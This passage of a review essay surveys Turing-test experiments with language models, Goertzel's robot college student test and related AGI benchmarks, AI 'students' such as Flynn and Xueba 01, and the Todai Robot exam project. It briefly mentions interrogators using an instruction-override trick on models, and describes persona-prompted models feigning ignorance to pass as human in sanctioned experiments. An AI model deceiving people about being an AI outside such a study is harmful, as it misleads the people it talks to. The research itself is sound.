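Because five minutes may be too short to expose a good imitator, Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes. They recruited 205 new participants through Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models met the earlier studies' standard for passing. GPT-5's advantage over the human witnesses was only marginally significant after Jones and Bergen corrected for multiple comparisons.

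The difference between GPT-5's win rate of 59% and the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved on Prolific could be due to the model or the longer test, since both changed. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMa, because the model, the persona and the source of the participants stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, so interrogators still judged it to be the human more often than not. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine, so the extra ten minutes may have helped interrogators a little or not at all.

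### Small talk and feigned ignorance

Interrogators seldom asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. In 61% of the five-minute games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%).

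The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions. The Loebner Prize winner Joseph Weintraub had also recommended gibberish. Few people used these tactics, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the tactics worked or whether the better interrogators happened to choose them. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen think this is because people have written so much about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on their face. This explanation fits Turney's earlier finding that a program can learn human associations from text.

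Interrogators were also right more often when they cited something that a witness didn't know. One chose the human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". A model that answered every question correctly would therefore be easier to identify. Turing expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, but a modern model has to hide what it knows about almost every subject. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". He says the models won by making the sort of mistakes people make, whereas he thinks Turing had problem-solving intelligence in mind.

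Jones and Bergen think the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI. This explains how a machine can beat real people at seeming human. It also means results may change quickly as people learn what to expect from machines, even if the machines stay the same.

The effect of the persona supports this interpretation. GPT-4.5 won about twice as often with the persona as without it, although its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. Jones and Bergen deny that this undermines the pass, since every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into the model. This fairly answers the objection that GPT-4.5 didn't really pass, but it doesn't justify treating the win rate as a measure of intelligence, because adding a few lines about slang and shyness should not double such a measure.

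Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine that wins half its games has to seem more human than the people beside it. This argument is less convincing, because if interrogators decide mainly on writing style, a machine can win on style alone.

### A test with no time limit

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues reached the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026). In both this paper and an earlier version released in 2025, they challenge the claim that language models have passed, mainly because other researchers imposed time limits and pass marks that Turing never specified as part of his criterion.

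Temtsin and colleagues ran their games in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the interrogator in one room and the witnesses in another. Interrogators could take as long as they liked. They gave their verdict by sticking notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on two laptops. Each of the 185 participants played only once. The researchers excluded computer science and philosophy students from the games with a computer, because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines.

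They also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman, and compared the machine with the men. Interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 games (43%), so the men fooled them in 21. When GPT-4-Turbo tried to pass as human, interrogators were right in 36 of 37 games (97%), so the machine won one game when it needed about 21 to match the men. Interrogators did no better than chance in the game between a man and a woman, so a 50% pass mark would have given the same verdict as Turing's criterion.

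### Model, prompt, duration or judges

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that machines passed the earlier tests because the time limits were short. Their interrogators took 14 minutes on average to identify the computer, and only four of the 74 games, counting both kinds, ended within five minutes.

Duration is probably not the main explanation. The 15-minute games that GPT-5 and LLaMa passed were slightly longer than the average game that GPT-4-Turbo failed, and in the Canterbury data, interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games. Short games can also expose a weak machine. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (first released in 2022), Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues had interrogators question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo through a phone app, with a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The interrogators were right every time. Some of the clues had little to do with intelligence.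 The machine's answers differed from the human's in length and timing, and it sometimes said it was an AI.

The best evidence that models don't pass simply because the games are short comes from a newer model that passed without a time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. They expected it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 interrogators, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine, and 3 were too unsure for their answers to be counted.

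With so few games, interrogators in general could still have a modest ability to spot this model, but one far below the 97% at Canterbury. The questioning was also less thorough than the length of the games suggests. Each participant was questioning others and answering questions at the same time, and interrogators asked only about five questions on average.

The choice of model matters. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2, and GPT-4o, from the same generation as GPT-4-Turbo, did no better than ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's test. Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier three-party test in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games of seven minutes each. They suggest that their own result may apply to other language models, and that it may take several more generations of models before anyone needs to repeat such a test. The Finnish result makes them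 look too pessimistic about the models.

But the older models in these games also had worse instructions. At Canterbury, GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to play a student at the university and make frequent grammatical errors, but also to answer "in formal language", while Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. In an earlier two-party study, Jones and others found that interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time when the models had a suitable persona. These figures suggest that GPT-4-Turbo would have won more than one game at Canterbury with a better prompt, but they don't show that it would have passed, because the two-party game is easier.

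The Canterbury prompt also included an instruction to wait before answering, as if thinking and typing. A model that only produces text can't do this, so unless the software added a delay, fast replies could have revealed that it was a machine.

Segersven and Henttonen made the result depend less on their own skill at writing prompts by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to suggest instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. It suggested the persona of a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who writes short, imperfect sentences, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. This is close to the persona that Jones and Bergen had found by trial and error. Bergen had said that models could seem human but were less able to work out how to do so, and by 2026 at least one model could do both. The researchers added one instruction of their own, to match the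 length of the human's answer, which removed a clue that interrogators might have used.

The interrogators also differed, although it is hard to say how much of the gap this explains. The students at Canterbury and San Diego were of similar age, and neither group consisted of experts. But the Canterbury interrogators played a single game in a supervised room after rehearsing with the software, so they may have taken more care than people playing several rounds online. The setting or the prompt does seem to have made GPT-4-Turbo unusually easy to spot. If its true win rate had been 21%, like GPT-4o's, it would have had about a 0.2% chance of winning one or fewer of 37 games.

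Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. But self-reported knowledge is a poor measure of expertise. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts for a later version of their study, and these experts recognised AI-written responses more accurately than other judges did. However, they only read finished texts and couldn't ask questions.

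Knowledge of a particular way of life may also help interrogators. Segersven and Henttonen describe a Turing test with rock climbers, in which the model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French predicted this about questions that depend on having a body. In the Finnish games, by contrast, local knowledge misled interrogators. They didn't expect a machine to write colloquial Finnish, and only 2 of the 23 judgements in which they cited it as a sign of a human were correct.

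On this evidence, an older model and a poor prompt probably account for most of the gap between the Canterbury result and the others. To separate these two causes, researchers would have to run GPT-4-Turbo under both kinds of prompt with the same interrogators. Another useful step, which Jones and Bergen suggest, would be to use expert interrogators against a model that ordinary people fail to detect. None of these three-party games did this, and none included the strongest models of late 2026.

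### Differences that people miss

When interrogators can't tell which witness is human, either the two witnesses write alike or they differ in ways the interrogators fail to use. A win rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Beyond pass or fail* by measuring the witnesses' text as well as the interrogators' verdicts.

Researchers collected answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, which psychologists use to test how well someone understands other minds. More than 3,800 human interrogators then read a story with one human answer and one machine answer, and had to say which was which. The same models also served as interrogators.

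First, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to tell human answers from AI answers by features such as length, typing errors, repetition and punctuation. It was 98% accurate with GPT-4's answers and 93% accurate with GPT-5's. So GPT-5 wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, but a reader who knew what to look for could still easily recognise its answers.

Zhao and colleagues found that people had difficulty telling GPT-5's answers from human ones. They measured performance with d′, which is zero for someone who guesses and rises as they get better at telling the two sources apart. When people had to pick out the human answer, their d′ was 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 on the same task. It correctly treated typing errors as a sign of a human, and dense punctuation and repetition as signs of a machine.

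The same text could therefore pass with human judges and fail with a machine judge. The texts were short written answers rather than conversations, and the clues may not be very robust, since a persona prompt that asks for careless typing could remove some of them. But the experiment shows that people's failure to find a difference is poor evidence that there is none.

The largest study of this kind supports the same conclusion. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, is the final version of the project that began with the 2022 preprint. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three involved language (captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation), and three involved vision (naming an image's main colour, listing the objects in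 it and predicting where people would look). They then ran 72,191 tests in which 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decided whether a response came from a person or a machine.

In the conversation task, judges correctly identified human speakers 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time. The average of the two, 56.5%, is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the machines were far from the state of the art in 2026. Judges took Blenderbot, an older chatbot, for a human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine, slightly more often than they recognised people talking to each other as human.

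Judges in the larger study struggled with such old systems, even though interrogators in the phone app had identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time. This is probably because the judges read finished conversations on set topics, in which neither speaker was trying to expose the other. In the live game, the interrogator chose the questions and could compare both answers. This difference helps explain why Turing's format is demanding, and suggests that people who casually read a machine's messages are much easier to fool than people who set out to question it.

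Simple AI judges did better than people on most of the tasks. In the earlier version of the study, people recognised 50% of machine-generated eye movements and 63% of human ones, while a basic classifier recognised about 80% of both. Zhang and colleagues also found that a system's ability to pass as human had very little to do with its scores on standard measures of performance. One captioning system scored higher than another on caption quality but was worse at imitating people. If that holds more widely, a high win rate is weak evidence of a machine's skill at the task itself.

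### Imitating a particular person

In all these tests, the machine could pose as any made-up person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a harder version, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine has to pass as a specific person the interrogator already knows.

For the demonstration, the researchers built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. The interrogators were 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. In some rounds the system played against the real author, and in others against a friend who was also pretending to be the author. Each round lasted up to ten minutes, and the players discussed a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

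Interrogators chose the system over a friend in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26). The 95% confidence interval for choosing the real author is about 43% to 82%, so interrogators may have been guessing or may have been quite good at recognising their friend. Wellyanto and colleagues say that the study could detect only large effects, and offer the game itself as their main contribution.

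The rules also protected the system by requiring players to keep to the set topic, because a question such as what the interrogator gave the author for a birthday would have exposed it at once. This restriction suits a study of how people recognise each other's style and personality, but it rules out the questions that a suspicious friend would ask first. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a related study, in which acquaintances of a volunteer ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The imitations did far better with strangers than with people who knew the volunteer.

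## Goertzel's college student test and the machines that have enrolled

In a 2012 statement that MIRI quotes, Ben Goertzel said he would accept that someone had created an AGI when a robot could enrol in a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans" and get its degree. This alternative to the Turing test takes years instead of minutes, and the machine doesn't have to pretend to be human. In June 2011, Goertzel and Wigmore had listed a Robot College Student test among the obvious ways to recognise human-level AGI, and specified that the university must judge the robot exactly as it would judge a human.

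The online form appeared in October 2012, in an overview of Goertzel's design for a general intelligence, then partly built in the open-source OpenCog software. In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) describes a Physical University Test, in which the system controls a robot that attends university and graduates, and an Online University Test, in which the system attends and graduates from an online university. His list of tests also includes the Turing test and a test in which an AI publishes original scientific papers based on ideas from its own reading. Goertzel credits the list to the roadmap by Adams and colleagues, but the school scenarios in the published roadmap stop at high school.

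Goertzel's statement makes the robot's degree a sufficient condition for AGI, not a necessary one. The CogPrime overview says only that such goals "plausibly" characterise human-level AGI. *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Park, 2020) calls both the Turing test and the robot college student test "sufficient" but intractable.

### What a student has to do

Goertzel left the details to the university, which already has rules for deciding who graduates. In practice, a student has to do roughly the following.

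| Task | Robot form | Online form |
|---|---|---|
| Gain admission | Yes | Yes, though some online universities admit anyone |
| Choose courses that add up to a degree | Yes | Yes |
| Get to class, see the board, hear the lecturer | Yes | No; lectures arrive as video or text |
| Learn new material over several years | Yes | Yes |
| Deal with teachers and classmates | Face to face | In writing or on video calls |
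| Do projects | Including laboratory and studio work | Only what a student can do from a computer |
| Sit examinations | In person | Usually at a computer |

The main difference in the online form is that it doesn't require a body. This is an advantage if the aim is to test intelligence, since a robot's failure to climb stairs shows little about its mind. But Goertzel had a reason to keep the robot. One of the claims behind CogPrime is that human-like general intelligence needs senses and movement roughly like ours, though he admitted that nobody knew how close the resemblance had to be.

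Neither form specifies a subject or a university. A chemistry degree involves years of laboratory work, unlike a philosophy degree, and a developer who wants publicity will choose whichever degree suits the machine. The probability that a machine without general intelligence passes therefore depends on the degree and the university. Anyone who wants to treat a pass as decisive ought to name the degree beforehand.

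Graduating usually requires a pass in nearly every course, which makes the test harder than an average mark would suggest. Suppose a degree consists of 40 courses and a machine has a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing them all is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%. If the university allows one resit per course, the chance of passing each course rises to 99%, and the chance of graduating to 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. So a routine regulation about resits can matter more than the difficulty of the questions. Real failures wouldn't be independent, of course. A machine that can't design an experiment will fail the resit for the same reason that it failed the first time, and this is the kind of gap that the test ought to expose.

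### Learning, or already knowing

The student can say that it is a machine, as can the candidate in Turing's viva. It has no reason to misspell words or feign ignorance, and knowing more than its classmates earns it better marks instead of exposing it as a machine. The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in San Diego would not help in an organic chemistry exam.

A degree also takes years, and later courses build on earlier ones. The test's biggest advantage over a conversation seems to be that a student must learn things it didn't know when it arrived. Universities assume this learning happens rather than checking it directly, because new human students rarely know the third-year material already.

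Goertzel came across this problem in 2011, in the discussion under his essay with Wigmore. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, said that a coffee-making robot would interest him only if it could also show a history of learning the skills involved. Goertzel called the approach sensible but thought people could game it by programming in the finished ability and having the system reveal it step by step, as though it were maturing.

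A university transcript is a history of this kind, so his objection applies to his own test. With language models, the trick can happen without anyone intending it. A model trained on the standard textbooks may be able to answer most of the final-year questions on its first day, and its transcript would look like that of a student who had spent three years learning the material. An examiner who wanted to measure learning could set the final examination before the course as well as after it, or teach something that nobody had written down when the model was trained. Either would be a sensible addition, but the test would then differ somewhat from the one human students take.

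Failing to get a degree is even weaker evidence about a machine's intelligence than getting one. Most capable people in history never had a degree. Michael Faraday, who discovered electromagnetic induction, left school early, trained as a bookbinder and never went to university. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with adults who have finished secondary school, many of whom would struggle to get a degree. A machine also needs a university to admit it, which has nothing to do with its intelligence.

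### Why Goertzel wanted to test for the finish

The abstract of Goertzel's 2014 survey gives a robot graduating from elementary school or university as an example of a relatively straightforward measure of human-level AGI. Goertzel considers partial progress harder to measure, and he explains the difficulty with the hypothesis from his 2011 essay with Wigmore.

They called it "tricky cognitive synergy" and offered two reasons why a simple specialised program might beat an incomplete general intelligence at any single task. Components that have to cooperate may be harder to build than components that work alone, and they may also have to be more complicated. In their experience with OpenCog, integrating a process closely with the others took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.

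Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers needn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. Outsiders might suspect that this conclusion is merely convenient for developers, since a nearly finished project and one making no progress would look much the same to them. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated this suspicion and said they would love a rigorous way to measure intermediate progress, partly to convince sceptics and funders.

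The roadmap that Goertzel co-wrote with Adams and others is more optimistic. It lists 14 broad areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. They write that if a system did well in half of these areas in several scenarios, its creators could justifiably claim very substantial progress toward human-level general intelligence, and that at 90% they could claim to have almost reached it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system with eight of its ten components may be badly impaired.

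Progress since then supports the roadmap, at least on this point. Language models have improved fairly steadily across a wide range of tasks, and have often outperformed programs built for just one of them. Someone who still believes in tricky cognitive synergy can reply that language models are very broad specialised programs, not incomplete general intelligences. But then they need another way to recognise an incomplete general intelligence, and the hypothesis was meant to explain why nobody has such a method.

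### School, kitchen and workplace

The roadmap group ordered its scenarios to follow a child's development. In the preschool scenario, a robot or virtual agent moves between a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation and a chest of balls, while researchers give it versions of the tasks that psychologists use with young children. In one task, Ben moves a ball to a different box while Sam is out of the room, and the agent has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. In the reading scenario, a system works through the grade-school curriculum and takes the usual assessments. It starts with books that tell much of the story in pictures, and later has to judge, as a critic would, whether a book is fair and accurate.

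The test most similar to the college student test takes place in a real high school classroom. The agent appears on a big screen as an avatar in a virtual copy of the room. It receives the textbook and the lesson in symbolic form, so it doesn't have to recognise speech or keep its balance. Where software can't yet translate what happens in the room, staff do it without the students' knowledge. An observer would have to make sure that these staff pass on only what people said and did, without adding any understanding of their own.

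This scenario is better than a degree in one respect, because it would give examiners information that a degree certificate barely shows. They would assess how the agent solves problems as well as whether it gets the answer, and they could survey its classmates or measure its effect on how much they learn.

The coffee test came from a remark by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted in 2007 that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the roadmap's version, the robot knocks at the door, explains itself to a householder with no special knowledge of robots, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It can ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

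Adams and colleagues thought that this test would be extremely difficult to cheat, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. Yet the year before, Goertzel and Wigmore had listed it among the tests that a good share of AGI researchers suspected a narrow system could pass. Goertzel co-wrote both pieces, so he may have been unsure. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) is sceptical of such practical tests, because completing a task for which people need intelligence would indicate that a machine has intelligence, but not necessarily general intelligence.

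Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a test based on paid work. In a 2005 passage that the roadmap quotes, he wrote that real human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. This makes the ability to do most paid work a necessary condition for AGI, whereas Goertzel treated earning a degree as a sufficient one.

Whether the employment test is also sufficient depends on how the machine passes. A company might automate thousands of jobs with thousands of separate programs. Nilsson urged researchers not to do this. He wanted a single system that could learn any of the jobs, as a person can. The roadmap group calls the shortcut a "big switch statement", a collection of narrow programs with simple code that picks the right one. A degree is more vulnerable to this shortcut than the employment test, because 40 courses need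 at most 40 programs.

Nilsson also relaxed his test so that machines need only have the potential to do the jobs, whether or not employers replace anyone, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear. To make the test concrete, Luke Muehlhauser suggested in an essay for MIRI that researchers list economically important jobs and set a vocational examination for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. He conceded that this was a bit unfair, since probably no human could pass them all. Andrew Ng's 2026 test, in *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, is similar but covers only knowledge work at a computer.

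### Muehlhauser's order of difficulty

In 2013, Muehlhauser ranked four tests from easiest to hardest: the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot college student test and the employment test, which was his favourite. He hedged the order with "apparent" and "probably".

Language models have passed text-only Turing tests, as one would expect of the easiest item on the list. But Muehlhauser had in mind the harder version required for the Loebner Prize's $100,000 award. To win it, a program would have had to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation and also interpret sound and pictures. The tests in San Diego and Finland used only text, so they don't show that a machine could have won the award.

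The order of the next two tests, coffee and college, depends on whether the college test requires a robot. Without one, the college test probably becomes easier than the coffee test, because language models already earn passing marks on a good deal of written university work, while making coffee still requires pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. Muehlhauser's order looks natural because people can make coffee long before they can earn a degree. Adams and colleagues note that most ten-year-olds can do it reliably with a little experience. The order will be different for a machine that has been trained on most of the textbooks in print but has never held a cup.

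Ranking the employment test above the coffee test is easier to justify. The roadmap group describes making coffee as a special case of Nilsson's test, so a machine that could do every job on a full list, including a waiter's, could also make the coffee. Employment and the degree have no such link, since a machine might be able to do an accountant's work without being able to pass an accountancy course, or the reverse.

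Park considered the Turing test, the college test, and tests set in a kitchen or a preschool too difficult for practical use. They all assumed that the machine already had language, and he wrote that in 2020 nobody knew how to program an agent that could learn one. They also needed human participants, who are expensive and never behave the same way twice. He wanted a cheaper test that was still sufficient, and proposed that an agent has the capability for human-level AI if it starts with no language and acquires part of one in a suitable environment.

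In his proof, Park argues by induction that if an agent can learn the meaning of one new expression without relying on language it already has, it can go on to learn others until it can describe any experience. The step from learning one expression to learning the rest is doubtful, because a dog can learn the names of its toys but not the meaning of "mortgage". Language models raise a different difficulty, since they begin training with no language and end up fluent. Park's conditions exclude them because he required an agent to connect words with what it senses and does. Even so, language was one of the first broadly human abilities that machines acquired, and the tests Park thought it put out of reach came within reach much sooner than he expected.

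### Flynn in Vienna

The University of Applied Arts Vienna admitted an AI program called Flynn to its digital art programme. Teachers interviewed Flynn on a laptop in February 2025, and when one of them asked what it thought of human students, it answered in a synthetic voice, "That's a loaded question!"

Chiara Kristler and Marcin Ratajczyk, students at the same university, had built Flynn as an art project. Wu, in *Meet Flynn*, describes it as a combination of existing tools: a language model to write its replies, a voice agent to speak them, an image generator for its artwork and a database for its memory. Its instructions were to act like a college student. According to Min, in *This AI successfully applied to become an art student at a university*, Flynn went through the same application process as anyone else, with a portfolio, an interview and a suitability test. Liz Haas, the head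 of the department, said that no written rule required students to be human, because nobody had thought of it.

Flynn began attending some classes in March 2025, before its official enrolment that autumn. Its teachers planned to grade its work and said it could in theory work towards a diploma. Melissa Logan, one of its lecturers, was so pleased with its contributions that she joked about telling the other students to follow its example.

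Unlike a human student, Flynn needs someone to set it up on a laptop or tablet for each class, and it speaks only when prompted. Kristler explained that it would otherwise be a distraction and would probably dominate the conversation, since AI systems are bad at knowing when to stay silent. Students in a seminar have to judge when to speak, but Flynn's developers left that judgment to the people prompting it.

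They also curate the images that Flynn generates and adjust the instructions and preferences in its memory. Choosing which pictures to show is a large part of an artist's work. If Flynn produces 50 images and Kristler, an art student herself, picks the best three, a good grade partly reflects her judgment. Wu doesn't say how much they reject, which one would need to know to divide the credit.

The project's makers never offered it as a test of general intelligence, so none of this is a criticism of it. Kristler called AI a vessel of collaboration and said she and Ratajczyk did not see it as a substitute for human agency. Anika Meier, another lecturer, described Flynn's artwork as an ongoing performance.

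Bina48, an earlier robot student, also depended on collaboration. It took a college class with the professor William Barry and, according to VOA Learning English, finished it by giving a presentation on love with another student. Barry hoped that teachers would use such machines as teaching aids, which is a different goal from Goertzel's.

### Xueba 01 in Shanghai

Xueba 01 is a humanoid robot, so it looks more like the robot Goertzel described. It is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 32 kilograms. The Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted it as a doctoral student in the summer of 2025, with a ceremony at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

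The robot's two supervisors also helped create it. Li Qingdu, a professor at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology, led the team that developed it and founded the company that produced it. Wang (2025), in *Humanoid robot enrolls in doctoral drama program*, reports that Yang Qingqing, a professor at the theatre academy, designed its appearance and is its academic adviser. Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025) names Li as the other supervisor. The two institutions, which had agreed to work together in 2021, also designed the doctoral programme for robots, including the competencies that a robot should acquire.

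So Xueba 01 did not enter an existing human programme under the same conditions as human students. Neither report describes an entrance examination or a competing applicant. Over four years, the robot is supposed to study the movements, routines and performance techniques of traditional Chinese opera, and complete task challenges, reports and performances. A serious failure would reflect badly on supervisors who had built the robot and written its curriculum, which is a good reason to want outside examiners.

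Its training also differs from a student's. In September 2025, Li said that the robot could "sing" pieces from Henan, Shanghai and Peking opera, but its movements still lacked smoothness and aesthetic appeal. To improve them, the engineers record professional performers with motion capture and train the robot on the recordings. Yang's part is closer to ordinary teaching. She might explain a character's background and motives, and the robot's language software then generates ideas for performing the role.

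Xueba 01 and a human opera student differ in who notices a fault and decides how to correct it, although both arguably learn from data that others supply, whether through motion capture or a master's demonstration. The roadmap group's first requirement for an AGI was that its programmers should not have to reprogram it for new tasks, though it might dramatically change its own structure. Adams and colleagues compared reprogramming Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, for a new field to performing brain surgery on a person whenever they faced a new sort of task. By that standard, the engineers' work on Xueba 01 is closer to surgery than to teaching, although Li hopes that it will eventually learn directly from video.

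Neither machine has had time to provide the evidence Goertzel asked for. Xueba 01 is not due to finish its four-year programme until 2029, and at the end of 2026 Flynn would be at most a little over a year past its official enrolment date.

### Why admission proves so little

Universities use portfolios and interviews, like exam scores, to predict how applicants will do, but what these predict about a person may not hold for a machine. A language model can give a fluent interview about its interest in experimental media even if it could not finish a project without help.

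Meier pointed out that Flynn was not taking a place from a human student. That was fair to the other applicants, but it also meant that Flynn avoided the usual competition, because the department could admit it without deciding that it was better than anyone else. She and Logan also wanted Flynn there because they thought it would enrich the human students' education and because they enjoyed the debate it caused.

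Suppose that a department would admit an interesting machine 80% of the time whether or not it had general intelligence. An observer who gave the machine a 10% chance of being an AGI before it was admitted should still give it 10% afterwards, because the admission was equally likely either way. In Flynn's case, we also know that the department admitted a set of tools that anyone could have obtained in early 2025.

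Grades would be better evidence, especially over several years and from teachers with no stake in the result. But unlike Turing's interrogator, these teachers know which student is the machine, and a lecturer who is charmed by a robot or resents it may let that affect the grade. Anonymous marking solves this for written examinations, but it is much harder to arrange for a seminar or an opera performance, the parts of a degree that a machine can't prepare for by reading.

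## University examinations and coursework given to AI models

Goodwill, which helped Flynn and Xueba 01 get into art school, matters less in written examinations. Researchers have tested machines on parts of such examinations for decades. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) lists work from as early as 1997 on synonym questions from TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and a later project on China's college entrance examination. In 2011, the mathematician Noriko Arai and her colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) started a more ambitious project, the Todai Robot, to build a program that could pass the entrance examination of the University of Tokyo, or Todai.

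The "robot" was only software. Miyao, one of the researchers, told NII that they were making a robot brain, not a machine that would walk through the university gate. Arai had recently written a book predicting that computers would do half of all white-collar work by 2030, and few Japanese readers took it seriously. She told ACM ByteCast (2023) that just before Christmas 2010 she asked a young AI researcher whether an AI could pass a university entrance examination by 2020. He said he wouldn't be surprised if one did, and if he had said no, she would probably have dropped the idea.

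The examination has two stages. More than half a million school leavers a year sat the first, a national multiple-choice test called the Center Test, and about the top 0.5% got into Todai. A candidate needed about 80% across seven subjects to reach the second stage, which asks for written answers in four subjects (Arai and Matsuzaki, 2014, *The impact of A.I. on education*). Arai wanted to find out which intellectual skills people still had an advantage in.

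### A different program for each subject

Teams from universities and companies each worked on the subjects that suited their research, and the robot's mark in each subject was the best team's mark.

Most history questions in the Center Test ask whether a statement is true. To answer them, a program has to recognise whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Yasunari Kawabata won the Nobel Prize for his novel *Snow Country*" implies that he wrote *Snow Country*, but "Yasunari Kawabata criticised *Snow Country*" doesn't, although it shares about as many words with that conclusion. In an international competition on questions of this kind, the best system got 57% right. For history essays, the program retrieved sentences from textbooks and Wikipedia, arranged them and polished the result.

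The mathematics program worked quite differently. It translated each problem into formal logic and then applied an algorithm called quantifier elimination, which removes phrases such as "there is an x". For example, a problem might ask when the equation x² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution. The algorithm replaces

there is a real x such that x² + bx + c = 0

with the equivalent condition

b² − 4c ≥ 0

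which no longer mentions x. The hard part was to get from ordinary Japanese to a formula short enough for the algorithm to handle.

The robot's total was the sum of marks from separate systems, none of which could have completed the whole examination. This is close to the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues described, and Arai never presented the robot as anything else.

The robot took mock examinations that Japanese cram schools also gave to thousands of students. The schools report a deviation score, which places a mark relative to the other candidates:

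deviation score = 50 + 10 × (mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation

An average candidate gets 50. If marks follow a bell curve, a score of 57 is above about three-quarters of candidates' scores, and 76 is above more than 99% of them. The 2015 and 2016 results come from NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), the press release that announced the final round.

| Mock examination | Robot's mark | Students' average | Deviation score |
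|---|---|---|---|
| Center Test, 2013 | 387 of 900 | 459.5 | 45.0 |
| Center Test, 2015 | 511 of 950 | 416.4 | 57.8 |
| Center Test, 2016 | 525 of 950 | 437.8 | 57.1 |
| Todai mathematics (science), 2016 | 80 of 120 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| Todai mathematics (humanities), 2016 | 46 of 80 | 19.9 | 68.1 |
| Todai world history, 2016 | 16 of 60 | 14.5 | 51.8 |

The robot's marks on the 2016 Center Test gave it at least an 80% chance of admission to some department at 535 of Japan's 756 universities, but they were too low for the University of Tokyo (Todai).

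These totals reflect a good deal of human help. In physics, people rewrote the questions in a form the software could process. In the two Center Test mathematics papers of 2016, they added missing dictionary entries and corrected some of the program's readings of ambiguous phrases. Without those corrections, the robot would have scored 43 on each paper instead of 70 and 59, and its total would have been 482. Without the 62 marks for physics as well, its total would have been 420, slightly below the average candidate's. The exception is the science mathematics paper for Todai, on which the program went from the Japanese text to the answer without human help and solved four of the six problems completely.

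### Where the Todai Robot stopped

The English team scored 95 out of 200 in both 2014 and 2016. Higashinaka (2017), in *英語問題への挑戦から分かった技術的課題*, argues that the team had still made progress, and shows that the newest version of its program outscored earlier ones on the same papers. The program had become good at single sentences. On past papers, it put jumbled words in the right order 96% of the time, using a language model trained on 1.9 billion sentences. But it chose the correct missing line in a conversation from four options only 45% of the time, and it was unreliable on questions about longer passages. The team tried several kinds of deep learning on these problems, and most did little better than guessing.

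Higashinaka blamed a shortage of training data and the unsolved problem of how a program should handle meaning. Arai emphasized the problem of meaning. When the project gave up on Todai in November 2016, more than five years before its deadline, she told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum."

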